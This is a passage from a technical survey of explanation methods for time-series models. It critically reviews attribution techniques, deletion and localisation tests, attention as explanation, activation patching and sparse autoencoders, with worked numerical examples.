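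timeXplain, the framework of Mujkanovic and colleagues, needs no access to the network's internals. It runs KernelSHAP with time slices, frequency bands or summary statistics as the players. To remove a frequency band, it filters the band out or swaps in the same band from another series. To remove the mean or the standard deviation, it rescales the whole series to a replacement value. An analyst can therefore test directly for the reliance on level or variance that a flat step map conceals.

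### The domain as an assumption

All of these methods produce a map in whichever domain the analyst picks, whether or not the model uses features of that kind. Suppose a model outputs the reading at step 30 and ignores the rest, and the series is a pure wave of five cycles. The time map attributes the whole output to step 30, while the frequency map attributes it to the five-cycle wave, since no other wave contributes to that reading. Both maps add up to the output, but most people would conclude from the frequency map that the model detects a rhythm.

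Mujkanovic and colleagues call this the feature space assumption and warn about the reverse error, in which a model that uses only frequencies can appear to rely on a spike because removing the spike also changes the frequencies. They compared eight classifiers on up to 33 data sets and found that the time maps of RISE, which uses only frequencies, were much like those of a classifier that uses time intervals (median correlation 0.56). The maps alone can't show whether the two classifiers found related evidence or the time maps of RISE are artefacts.

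Showing explanations in both the time and frequency domains is safer than choosing one. Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, planted a short pattern and a dominant frequency in the same series. The time map of their network highlighted only the pattern, while the frequency map highlighted only the frequency. A single highlighted segment is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on a short pattern alone.

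To detect such cases automatically, they borrow the uncertainty principle from physics and signal processing. If a signal of N steps is non-zero at a steps and its Fourier transform is non-zero at b frequencies, then a·b is at least N. A time map concentrated on 5 of 100 steps and a frequency map concentrated on 4 frequencies would break this rule, since 5 × 4 is only 20. Rezaei and colleagues infer that two such maps must show different features. (Their actual test ignores very small scores, because few maps contain exact zeros.)

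The inference is too strong because the rule holds for a signal and its own transform, and two heat maps are not such a pair. The model that reads only step 30 also breaks the rule, with one step and one wave, although it uses a single feature. Their results give another reason for doubt, since LIME's maps for two of the networks broke the rule in 78 to 100 percent of the series that contained only the pattern or only the frequency.

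Altering the series can distinguish the two explanations more directly. Shifting the wave by a few steps changes the output of a model that uses the value at step 30, but not the output of a model that measures the wave's power.

### FreqLens

A developer can also build the domain into the model, so that nobody has to guess it afterwards. *FreqLens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) does this for forecasting. The model compares the input with 32 waves whose frequencies it learns in training, selects eight of them and passes each match to its own small network. The sum of the eight outputs is the frequency forecast. Because each wave adds the same amount whichever others are present, the output of its network is its Shapley value. A residual network also makes a forecast from the raw series, and the final forecast is a weighted average of this and the frequency forecast.

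On hourly traffic data, all five training runs ended with waves of about 24.6 and 11.8 hours. Chen and colleagues present this as the discovery of daily and half-daily cycles without prior knowledge, but the starting values weaken that claim. Training begins with periods spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 96 hours. With 32 periods, endpoints included, two start at 24.3 and 11.5 hours, so training barely changed them. A version without learnable frequencies forecast slightly better.

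On weather data, all five runs produced a "weekly" cycle of 160.0 hours. That is the longest period the model allows, because its formula limits periods to ten times the 16-hour input window.

The exact Shapley values may also explain very little of the forecast. When Chen and colleagues removed the top eight frequencies, the number the model selects by default, the weather forecast changed by about three millionths of a standard deviation. If that measurement is right, nearly all of the weather forecast comes from the residual network, which the method does not explain. In a separate test on traffic, training without the residual network raised the mean squared error from 0.27 to 3.14. Chen and colleagues respond that faithfulness is guaranteed by construction, but this is true only of the frequency forecast.

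## Testing whether a step attribution is correct

Nobody knows what the correct heat map for a patient's record looks like, so researchers test maps indirectly. In a deletion test, they remove time steps in order of their scores and measure how the prediction changes. In a localisation test, they plant a signal at known steps in artificial series, train a network on the series and check whether the high scores fall on those steps. Most of the comparisons in the earlier sections rely on one of these two tests. The tests often give conflicting results, and a poor map can pass either one.

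### Deletion tests

If a map is right, removing the top-ranked steps should change the prediction quickly, and removing the bottom-ranked steps should hardly change it. The degradation score combines the two. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, define it as

DS = (1/m) · Σ [p_least(i) − p_most(i)]

where p_most(i) is the predicted probability of the class after removing the i most relevant steps, p_least(i) is the same after removing the i least relevant steps, and the sum runs over m removals. The score lies between −1 and 1. Zero means that the order of removal makes no difference, and a negative score means that the low-ranked steps matter more than the high-ranked ones.

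Suppose a classifier gives a series of ten steps a probability of 0.90, and an analyst removes up to five of them in each order:

| Steps removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Least relevant first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Difference | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The average difference between the two rows is 0.48, a good result. The second row is necessary because a filler can lower a prediction at any position. If each replacement lowered the probability by 0.1 regardless of position, the first row would fall steadily even for a meaningless map, but the second row would be the same and the score would be zero.

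A random ranking can serve as the control instead. Li and colleagues included one in their forecasting test, and it passed for 7 to 17 percent of the forecast steps. The network's attention weights did slightly worse than the random ranking on two of the four data sets. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) reports that TimeX and TimeX++ did no better than random when they explained a classifier that first maps each stretch of the series to one of a set of learned concepts. Without the control, a small drop in accuracy could have been mistaken for a modest success.

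The number of neighbouring steps removed together also affects how methods rank. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) tested nine methods in two ways, first replacing the highest-scoring readings wherever they lay, then replacing an unbroken run around the highest score. GradCAM, which scores positions by the activity of a convolutional network's later layers, was among the best in the first test but scored comparatively low in the second. Replacing scattered readings leaves neighbours that carry the same information, while replacing a run favours methods whose high scores are clustered. Löffler and colleagues warn that each test favours the methods that resemble it.

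Results from one network may not carry over to another either. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* compares its method with several others on five clinical networks. Its method produced the largest average drop in the prediction on four of them. On one of these four, the drop was 0.086, compared with 0.060 for integrated gradients. On the fifth network, the drop was 0.016, compared with 0.067 for integrated gradients.

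Deletion tests use only the order of the scores, so they can't distinguish a map with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 from one with 0.51 and 0.49. A measure called infidelity also tests the sizes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives it as

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where I is a random change to the series and φ·I is the resulting change in the output that the scores predict. Suppose a map assigns 0.02 of risk to each beat per minute of heart rate. Lowering the heart rate by 5 should then lower the risk by 0.10. If the risk falls by only 0.04, the squared error is 0.0036. The measure needs scores per unit of change, which gradients provide and masks don't, and the result depends on which random changes the tester draws.

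### Series the network has never seen

The main flaw of deletion tests is that they give the network inputs unlike its training data. When the prediction drops, the cause may be the loss of information the network was using or the strangeness of the altered series.

Comparing the two orders of removal corrects for this only in part, because some replacements produce stranger inputs than others. Suppose the analyst has rescaled the data to a mean of zero and replaces removed readings with zero. Replacing a reading close to zero changes almost nothing, while replacing an extreme reading creates an abrupt notch in the series. If the network reacts to notches, a map that ranked readings by their distance from zero would score well without using the network.

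One remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the top-ranked steps from both the training and the test data and trains a new network on what is left. The new network has learned to handle the gaps, so a drop in its accuracy reflects lost information. But Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) object in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* that the result no longer concerns the original network. If that network relied on minute 30 of a heart-rate record, a retrained one can learn to use minute 31 and lose no accuracy. Minute 30 would then appear unimportant because minute 31 supplies the same information, even though the original network relied on minute 30.

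Their own remedy prepares the network in advance. The procedure, which they released as software under the name InterpretTime, works as follows:

1. During training, corrupt a randomly chosen amount of each batch of series.
2. Compute a heat map for each intact test series.
3. Corrupt the top-ranked steps in the same way as in training, and record how far the predicted probability falls.
4. Repeat this for larger and larger shares of the steps, and measure the area under the resulting curve.

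A second measure also gives a higher score to maps that rank unimportant steps lowest. The network's training data included corrupted series, so these should no longer fall outside its training distribution, and the analyst doesn't have to retrain it for every map.

Training on corrupted series helps a developer who is about to train a network, but a hospital can't apply it to one already in use. It may also change what the network learns. A network that often loses readings during training may learn to rely on several redundant ones, so its map doesn't describe the network that ordinary training would have produced. Random corruption also doesn't resemble every deletion test. A good map may put its ten top-ranked steps in one unbroken run, and deleting that run leaves a gap unlike the scattered ones the network saw in training. The training step can also reduce accuracy, which is why Papadeas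 and colleagues left it out of their comparison of segmentations.

### Effects that cancel

Jang and colleagues, who developed TIMING, found that deletion tests can also favor a wrong ranking when steps push the prediction in opposite directions. Suppose one reading raises a patient's predicted risk by 0.3, another lowers it by 0.3, and two minor readings raise it by 0.05 each. A correct ranking by size puts the two large effects first, but removing both readings at once leaves the prediction unchanged because their effects cancel. A ranking that wrongly puts the two minor readings first scores better on the test, because removing them changes the prediction by 0.1.

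To avoid this, they remove the readings one at a time and add up the size of every change along the way:

CPD = Σ ‖F(x after k removals) − F(x after k + 1 removals)‖₁

F is the list of class probabilities, and CPD stands for cumulative prediction difference. If we count only the probability of death in the example, the correct ranking now gets 0.6 and the bad one gets 0.1. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the lowest-ranked readings first, so a small total is good.

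An experiment on a mortality model supports their diagnosis. When they removed the tenth of the readings with the largest absolute integrated-gradients scores, 97.4 percent of the predictions stayed the same. When they ranked the same scores by sign, so that the removed readings all pushed in one direction, only 85.5 percent stayed the same. Changing only the ranking made integrated gradients perform better on this test than extremal masks, which left 93.0 percent of the predictions unchanged.

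On the same task, which uses the MIMIC-III hospital database, the new measure ranks the methods very differently from an ordinary deletion test. The table compares the cumulative difference over 50 removals with the drop in the model's confidence when 20 percent of the readings are removed together. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Cumulative difference | Drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|
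| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.001 |
| Extremal masks | 0.204 | 0.234 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | −0.009 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 0.127 |

The new measure comes from the team whose method scores best on it, and in one respect it can favour that family of methods. Suppose a model turns a raw score of 0 into a probability of 0.5, and four readings contribute +2, +2, −2 and −2 to the raw score. If an analyst removes positive and negative readings alternately, the probability swings between 0.50 and 0.12, and the four changes add up to 1.52. If the analyst removes both positive readings first, the probability falls to 0.12 and then to 0.02, where the curve is nearly flat, before it climbs back. The changes then add up to only 0.96 for the same four readings. Jang and colleagues concede that alternating signs can inflate the measure and say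 that nobody should use the signs to arrange the order. But ranking readings by absolute size mixes the signs unintentionally, which can inflate the score, while a mask that favours readings supporting the prediction does not benefit in this way.

The filler may also raise the scores of TIMING and integrated gradients, since both start from a baseline of zero and the main test replaces the removed readings with zeros. With averages as the filler, TIMING's lead over plain integrated gradients shrinks from 0.024 to 0.005. But the matching filler can't explain the whole gap between these two methods and the mask methods. When Jang and colleagues removed 10 percent of the readings and filled in averages, the totals were 0.243 for integrated gradients, 0.154 for extremal masks and 0.017 for TimeX++.

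Another possible cause is the number of removals. Fifty readings are only about 3 percent of a record with 48 hours and 32 channels. ContraLSP produces nearly binary masks, which may give hundreds of readings almost the same top score and make the choice of the first fifty nearly arbitrary. This would explain why it did so badly over 50 removals but so well when a fifth of the record was removed at once.

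The two columns suit different users. The cumulative difference suits an engineer who wants to find every reading that moves the output, in either direction. It is less suitable for a doctor who wants the set of readings that together support a prediction of death, because readings that lower the risk also raise the score. For the doctor, removing the supporting readings together is a more direct test.

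### What an average hides

Most published results are averages over many series, and a good average can include useless attribution maps. In *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) corrupted the 15 percent of steps that DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks) ranked highest in artificial series. The average normalised drop in the prediction was 0.66. In two of the four series they show, the top-ranked steps clustered on the burst of fast waves that defined the class, and the drop was large. In the other two, the steps were scattered across the whole series and the prediction barely changed. A doctor looking at one patient's map therefore can't tell from the average whether that map is useful.

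Wei and colleagues propose reporting the shape of the distribution of drops as well as its mean. They also point out that a small drop doesn't always mean a bad map, because the size of the drop also depends on how close the series is to the boundary between classes. Suppose removing the same evidence lowers two patients' raw scores by 2 each. The first patient's risk falls from 0.55 to 0.14, while the second's falls only from 0.99 to 0.93, so the same correct map looks about seven times better for the first patient.

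The results can also differ systematically between classes. Baer and colleagues tested five attribution methods with two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on four public data sets. They suspected that networks learn to associate certain filler values with certain classes. For example, if a network associates a flat trace with "normal", replacing steps with zeros pushes every series towards "normal". The replacement then sharply lowers the network's confidence in a prediction of "faulty" but not in a prediction of "normal", however good the attribution map is.

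To expose such cases, they subtract a penalty from the average degradation score. For two classes, the penalty is half the difference between the class scores, so the adjusted score equals the worse class's score when both classes have the same number of series. On the FordA data set, integrated gradients averaged 0.173 for InceptionTime with zeros as the filler, but the adjusted score was 0.000, so one class must have scored zero and the other about 0.35. The fillers with the best averages often had the largest gaps between classes.

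Baer and colleagues also tried constant fillers from −2 to 2. For occlusion maps of ResNet on FordA, the score of the worse class was 0.010 with a filler of 0.5 and −0.094 with a filler of −1.5. The maps were the same in both cases, but the negative score suggests that they rank the steps of one class backwards. These results fit the idea that networks link fillers to classes, but they come from only four data sets and two networks, and the size of the effect varied between data sets.

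Scoring each class separately takes no extra work, since the test already records the class of each series. Separate scores matter most when one class is rare. In the benchmark where 13 percent of intensive care stays end in death, an average over all patients mostly reflects the attribution maps of survivors.

### Planted signals

Localisation tests need no fillers. The tester plants a signal in the series, so the right answer seems to be known, and several measures can compare a map with it. Suppose the signal occupies a window from step 4 to step 6 of a ten-step series, and a map gives 0.10 to step 1, 0.50 to step 4, 0.15 to step 5, 0.25 to step 8 and nothing to the other steps. The share of the credit inside the window is 0.65. Two of the three highest scores are inside it, a proportion of 0.67. The highest score is also inside it, so the map passes the simplest test, the pointing game.

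The weak point of this test is its assumption that the network uses the whole planted signal and nothing else. Turbé and colleagues raise this objection to the benchmark by Ismail and colleagues, who planted blocks of shifted values. A network may need only part of a block to identify the class. If it uses only step 4 in the example, a perfectly faithful map puts all its credit there and misses two-thirds of the window. Turbé and colleagues therefore designed artificial data in which a network has to combine at least two features and learn how they change over time. This makes the task more realistic, but we still can't tell which parts of the features a given network uses.

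Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, ran deletion and localisation tests on the same attribution maps. They made eight data sets of noisy 150-step series. Each series contained one pattern, a level shift, pulse, sine wave or trend, planted at a random position. In half of the data sets, the pattern was twice as high in one class as in the other, and in the rest it was twice as long (60 steps instead of 30). They explained the predictions of ResNet and InceptionTime with plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. Both networks classified at least 90 percent of the series correctly on every data set except one, where InceptionTime reached 72 percent.

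On most data sets, localisation and deletion led to opposite conclusions about which class had the better attributions. Localisation scores were better for the class with the higher or longer pattern on seven of the eight data sets, while deletion scores were better for the other class on six. For occlusion maps of ResNet on the sine waves of different heights, the localisation score was 0.31 for the low waves and 0.68 for the high ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The degradation score from the deletion test, with zeros as the filler, was 0.56 for the low waves and 0.23 for the high ones. Across individual series, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the data set and class.

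Most of the reversal comes from ResNet. Averaged over attribution methods and fillers, its published scores favour the lower or shorter pattern on all six data sets with pulses, sine waves or trends. InceptionTime's scores do so on only two of the six, so its deletion and localisation scores usually favour the same class. This suggests that the two tests don't have to conflict, and that whether they do depends on how the particular network responds to the filler.

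Baer and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed, when scoring localisation, that a good map covers the whole pattern, whereas a network may rightly use only part of it. For example, a network can recognise a level shift from its two edges. The maps seemed to concentrate on these change points, so they scored poorly for coverage. In the data sets where patterns differ in length, some of the evidence lies outside the window. A 30-step wave is short only because the next 30 steps contain no wave, so a faithful map could assign importance to those steps, even though they contain only noise.

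Jang and colleagues found a similar conflict on artificial series in which a hidden state decides which channel sets the label. ContraLSP found 85 percent of the relevant cells by the averaged recall measure, while TIMING found 43 percent. On cumulative prediction difference, TIMING scored higher, 0.208 to 0.158. Jang and colleagues respond that the network may not use the cells that generated the label. That is true, but the cumulative measure may also rank the methods wrongly because of the biases described above.

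Until recently, each team wrote its own code for planting signals, which made results hard to compare. In March 2026, *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) introduced a shared Python package for this purpose. The user chooses a background, such as noise or a seasonal pattern, and a feature for each class, such as a peak or a burst of oscillation. The package adds the feature to the background, records which steps contain it, and compares heat maps with this record using eight measures, including the three in the example above. It handles several channels, and other researchers can reproduce a data set from a short configuration file. It does not produce heat maps or run deletion tests, so an analyst has to combine it with other libraries.

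The package makes the test easier to repeat, but the test still relies on an assumption about what the network uses. Baer warns that a network may learn a shortcut if the classes accidentally differ in some other way. Rescaling can create such a difference. Suppose one class gets a block of height 3 on 20 of its 100 steps, and the other gets an oscillation that averages zero. Rescaling every series to a mean of zero then lowers the entire background of the first class by 0.6 (before any rescaling of the spread). A network could tell the classes apart from the background alone, and a faithful map would fail the test. The analyst can check for this by replacing the planted window, after rescaling, with fresh background from the same class and seeing whether the network keeps its accuracy, as it would if it relied on the shortcut.

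### Randomised weights and random scores

A program can also pass a localisation test without using the network. If the planted signal contains the highest values in the series, the program only has to highlight high values. To catch this, researchers use a sanity check that replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. The predictions become worthless, so an attribution map that reflects what the network learned should change completely.

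Löffler and colleagues applied this check to time series classifiers. They randomised the layers one by one, starting from the output, each time measuring how similar the new map was to the original. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP did well across all data sets. The maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back) and guided GradCAM often barely changed. Such maps may show shapes in the signal that would stand out whatever the network had learned.

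The check works better for rejecting methods than for approving them. Random scores would pass it, because scores drawn anew for each map would also change completely when the weights change. They would fail a deletion or localisation test, which is why those tests need random scores as a control. Löffler and colleagues also cite later work showing that the check's outcome depends on the data, and they advise against relying on the check alone.

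In their wider comparison, no method was best on all six qualities they scored. These included the result of this check, deletion and stability under noise, and scores on the different qualities were nearly uncorrelated. Integrated gradients, for example, did well on randomised weights but was below average when they removed single readings, perhaps because of its baseline. That below-average result contrasts with its strong results in the tests by Jang and colleagues, which used different data, different networks and a different way of adding up the changes. A method's rank in one test is therefore weak evidence of its rank in another.

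### Smoothness over time

Some researchers judge maps by whether they change gradually as new data arrive. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define a score for this called ERI-T:

ERI-T = 1 / (1 + average distance between successive maps)

A score of 1 means that the map never changes. The argument for the measure is that an operator has reason to distrust an explanation that changes completely from one hour to the next when the electricity load and its forecast barely change.

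But smoothness can come from the explainer instead of the network. In their own experiments, an explainer that returned the same map for every input scored a perfect 1.0. Gradient times input scored only 0.21, but a simple model built on the inputs it ranked highest explained 87 percent of the variation in the target, compared with zero for the constant explainer. Random scores also changed less over time than integrated gradients on all three time series data sets. On Norwegian electricity load, the average distance between successive maps was 0.006 for random scores and 0.949 for integrated gradients. Sengupta and colleagues say their wider index shows that random scores are extremely unstable. This is true when they add noise to the inputs, but random scores do better than a standard method on the temporal part of the index.

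They conclude that stability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. Smoothness over time, however, isn't even necessary. If a sensor fails at 10:00 and the network starts to rely on another one, a correct attribution map has to change abruptly. Maps of a sliding window can also appear to jump when nothing of substance has changed, if the test matches readings by their position in the window instead of by clock time.

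Several methods are designed to produce smooth maps. Dynamask, for example, penalises jumps between neighbouring steps. These maps may be easier to read, but their smoothness is not evidence about the network, because the same penalty would smooth a map of a network with random weights. A fairer test would compare how much the maps change over a period with how much the network's response to altered inputs changes over the same period.

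### What a good result certifies

For each test, the table gives the conclusion that a good result supports and one way a map can get the same result when that conclusion is false.

| Test | What a good result supports | How a poor map could also pass |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion in both orders | With this filler, the network responds more to high-ranked steps than to low-ranked ones | It ranks first the steps whose replacement looks strangest |
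| Deletion after training on corrupted series | The same, with less risk that strangeness caused the drop | It ranks first the steps whose removal leaves an unfamiliar pattern of gaps |
| Cumulative prediction difference | Removing high-ranked steps one by one moves the output, in either direction | Its order keeps the output swinging back and forth |
| Localisation | High scores fall where the tester planted the signal | It highlights unusual stretches and ignores the network |
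| Randomised weights | The map depends on what the network learned | It consists of new random scores each time |
| Smoothness | Successive maps are similar | It is the same for every input |

The tests are more useful together because a map that passes one without being correct usually fails another. A program that highlights high values fails the weight-randomisation test, random scores fail the deletion test, and a constant map fails both. An analyst choosing a method for a hospital could first discard those whose maps don't depend on the network's weights. The analyst could then run deletion tests on the rest, with at least two ways of filling the deleted steps, a random ranking for comparison and a separate result for each class. A localisation test would add evidence if the analyst first confirmed that the network relies on the planted signal.

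A method that passes all these tests can still produce a bad map for a particular patient. If a map assigns most of the credit to hour 30, the doctor's software can replace that hour in the patient's record with several plausible alternatives and show how the predicted risk changes. If the risk hardly changes, a neighbouring hour may contain the same information, so the software should also replace the surrounding hours before anyone concludes that the map is wrong.

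## Step scores and the computation inside the model

A heat map can score every step correctly without showing how the model combines the steps. Take three models that output 1 when two steps are present and 0 when both are missing. One needs both steps, another needs either of them, and the last adds 0.5 for each. Every step has a Shapley value of 1/2 in all three models, so the heat maps are identical, but the models respond differently when an analyst removes a step:

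| Model | Shapley value of each step | Output with one step removed | Pairwise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both steps | 1/2 | 0 | +1 |
| Needs either step | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |
| Adds 0.5 for each step | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the steps are two high lactate readings that set off an alarm, and one turns out to be a laboratory error. A doctor can't tell from the heat map whether correcting that reading will switch the alarm off.

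### Scores for pairs of steps

The last column separates the three models. A pairwise, or second-order, score compares what two steps do together with what each does alone:

v(both) − v(step 1 only) − v(step 2 only) + v(neither)

A positive interaction score means that the steps depend on each other, and a negative score means that they overlap. In a longer series, the score also depends on which other steps are present, so methods such as SHAP-IQ average it over subsets of those steps, much as a Shapley value does.

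Averaging can hide the rule again. Suppose an alarm sounds when at least two of three readings are high. When the third high reading is absent, the other two have a pairwise score of +1, because the alarm needs both. When the third is present, their score is −1, because either one is enough. The average is 0, and each reading has a Shapley value of 1/3. A model that adds 1/3 for each high reading has the same Shapley values and average pairwise scores. Only a score for all three readings together would distinguish it from the alarm. Even pairwise scores take a lot of computation, since the 816 cells of a 48-hour record with 17 channels form 332,520 pairs.

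In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested how well attribution methods handle logical rules. They built 21 small data sets in which AND, OR and XOR gates determine the class and some inputs are not used by any gate. Their XOR is true when exactly one input is true. They trained convolutional networks and transformers, kept those that classified everything correctly, and applied 14 methods. A saliency map failed if an input that the class depended on scored below one of the irrelevant inputs. Averaged over the classes, integrated gradients failed least often, on 26 percent of the series, while KernelSHAP failed on 45 percent. No method was reliable for every kind of rule, and XOR was usually the hardest.

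Some of these failures may be accurate descriptions of the networks. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that a network can classify every example correctly even if its output changes slightly when an irrelevant input changes.

To see what pairwise scores add, researchers averaged the scores that each value received at each position, then classified the series by summing these averages. They repeated this with pairs of values. For all 14 methods, the pairwise version agreed more closely with the network on average. With attention weights, agreement rose from 60 to 76 percent.

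However, only four of the methods measure pairs. For the other ten, Schwenke and Atzmueller copied each input's single score across all its pairs, so the gain came from recording which values occur together. GradCAM's copied scores reached 75 percent, while SHAP-IQ, which estimates interactions directly, reached 61 percent. The experiment shows that combinations of values carry information that single scores lose, but it is weak evidence for any particular way of measuring interactions.

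### Attention weights as step scores

Attention seems to provide step scores directly, because the network computes a weight for each position. RETAIN, a well-known time-series model that Choi and colleagues published in 2016, uses these weights to explain its predictions of illness from a patient's past visits. It summarises each visit separately, then adds up the summaries using weights from two recurrent networks. One produces a weight for each visit, and the other produces weights for the parts of each visit's summary. An analyst can therefore calculate how much each diagnosis in each visit adds to the prediction.

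This calculation treats the weights as fixed. RETAIN's recurrent networks read the visits from latest to earliest, so a recent visit also affects the weights of earlier visits. The recent visit's listed contribution leaves out this indirect effect.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer (Lim et al., 2021), a forecasting model, averages the weights from several attention heads into one weight for each past step. Its attention layer comes after an LSTM, so each position already contains information from earlier steps when it receives its weight.

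A position's attention weight also differs from its contribution. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 0, 1 and 5. Their contributions to the weighted sum are 0, 0.3 and 0.5, so the position with the largest weight contributes nothing.

The main dispute about attention as explanation began with text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. Neither expectation held consistently in the networks they tested, which read a text in both directions with LSTMs and then applied attention. In one negative film review, the network put most weight on "waste", but Jain and Wallace found weights that favoured "was" and gave practically the same prediction.

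Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence of weak agreement but objected to the experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Film reviews in the data average 179 words, and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights can lead to the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be a valid explanation without being the only one.

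The simplest of the tests they then proposed replaces the learned weights with equal ones. On a set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights can explain very little there. When the task was to detect whether hospital discharge notes mention diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Another test passes the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the LSTM's weights and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. The LSTM's weights had picked out useful words. On a similar task about anaemia, however, the alternative weights did as well as the originals (0.932 and 0.931). The test also shows only that the weights are useful to another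 network, not how the LSTM used them.

In Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention weights were a much better guide to the inputs when the network had not yet mixed information across positions. They measured the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients, holding the attention weights fixed. On the diabetes notes, the correlation was 0.38 to 0.47, depending on the class, for the LSTM network, and 0.68 for a network in which each position held information about its own word only. On a task that requires combining two facts, it was 0.17 for the LSTM and 0.84 for the other network.

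Transformers mix positions in every layer. Suppose position 3 takes 90 percent of its content from step 1 in the first layer, and the second layer then puts all its weight on position 3. A map of the second layer's weights highlights step 3, although most of the information came from step 1. Multiplying the weights of successive layers traces some of this movement but ignores the values to which the weights are applied. Many time-series transformers also begin with patches or convolutions, which mix neighbouring steps before the first attention layer.

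*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how this dispute pushed researchers from displaying attention weights towards changing the network and observing the effect. The simplest intervention is to remove an attention head, one of the attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer. Setting a head's output to zero can create internal values that never occur in normal use. Replacing the output with its average reduces that risk. Redundant heads, like redundant time steps, can look unimportant when a researcher removes them one at a time.

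### Copying values between runs

Activation patching replaces an internal value with a real one from another run of the same network. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on one series and save the internal values.
2. Run it on a second series, but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with the saved value.
3. Let the network finish the calculation and measure how the prediction changes.

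*Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a network that identifies which of nine speakers is pronouncing a Japanese vowel. Each recording has 12 channels and 25 time steps. The network has three convolutional layers followed by three transformer layers with eight heads each. It classified 97.6 percent of the test recordings correctly.

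They chose two recordings of the same speaker. The network identified one with almost complete confidence but gave the correct speaker a probability of only 0.11 for the other. They copied values from the successful run into the failed one, then repeated the experiment with another pair. The table shows how much the probability of the correct speaker changed, with layers and heads numbered from 0:

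| Copied component | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| All heads in layer 0 | +0.89 | +0.67 |
| All heads in layer 1 | +0.87 | +0.41 |
| All heads in layer 2 | +0.82 | +0.55 |
| Layer 0, head 6 | +0.68 | +0.15 |
| Layer 0, head 0 | +0.44 | −0.08 |
| Layer 0, head 3 | +0.26 | +0.19 |

Kalnāre and colleagues conclude that the first transformer layer matters most. In the first pair, though, copying any one of the three layers was enough to correct the prediction, and the three effects add up to 2.58, so they can't be shares of one total. The results for single heads support their conclusion better, because no head in the later layers changed the probability by more than 0.18. The heads that mattered varied between pairs; head 0, for example, helped a lot in the first pair but slightly hurt in the second.

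Single positions had much smaller effects. In the first pair, the largest was +0.13, from head 7 of layer 0 at position 21. For head 6, the effects of all 25 positions add up to 0.43, much less than the 0.68 from copying the whole head. Copying the five best combinations of head and position raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.54, but adding the sixth lowered it to 0.48.

Part of this mismatch may come from measuring the effect as a probability. As in deletion tests, the same change in the raw score shifts the probability by different amounts, depending on the probability's starting value.

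The positions are also hard to match to time steps. Before the first attention layer, the convolutions combine nine neighbouring steps, more than a third of the recording. The same part of the vowel may fall at different steps in different recordings. Kalnāre and colleagues cut or padded every recording to 25 steps, so a late position might hold the end of the vowel in one recording and only padding in another.

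The direction of copying matters too. Suppose two heads both detect high lactate, and later layers raise the alarm if either head does. Copying one head from a run with the alarm into a run without it switches the alarm on, but copying one head the other way changes nothing, because the other head keeps the alarm on. If the later layers require both heads, the first copy changes nothing and the second switches the alarm off. Running the experiment in both directions can therefore distinguish rules that have the same Shapley values. Kalnāre and colleagues copied only from successful runs into failed ones, so they found heads that can restore the correct answer. Their experiment doesn't show whether the network needs those heads when it already gets the answer right.

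### Sparse autoencoders

A single head or internal number may take part in detecting several unrelated patterns. Researchers call one version of this superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has numbers by letting them share. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the patterns. It is a small additional network that converts an internal vector x into a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. Training minimises a loss such as

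‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |z_j|

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets how strongly the loss favours few active entries. Each entry z_j is called a feature. To interpret one, an analyst looks at the series that activate it most strongly.

Kalnāre and colleagues found a feature that was most active around step 22 in several recordings of one speaker, all with peaks in three channels and a dip in a fourth. A heat map for one recording can't show that the network responds to the same pattern in other recordings. But the researchers did not change the feature to see whether the prediction depended on it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such features as candidates until an intervention confirms that they matter, and that confirmation covers only the kind of data tested.

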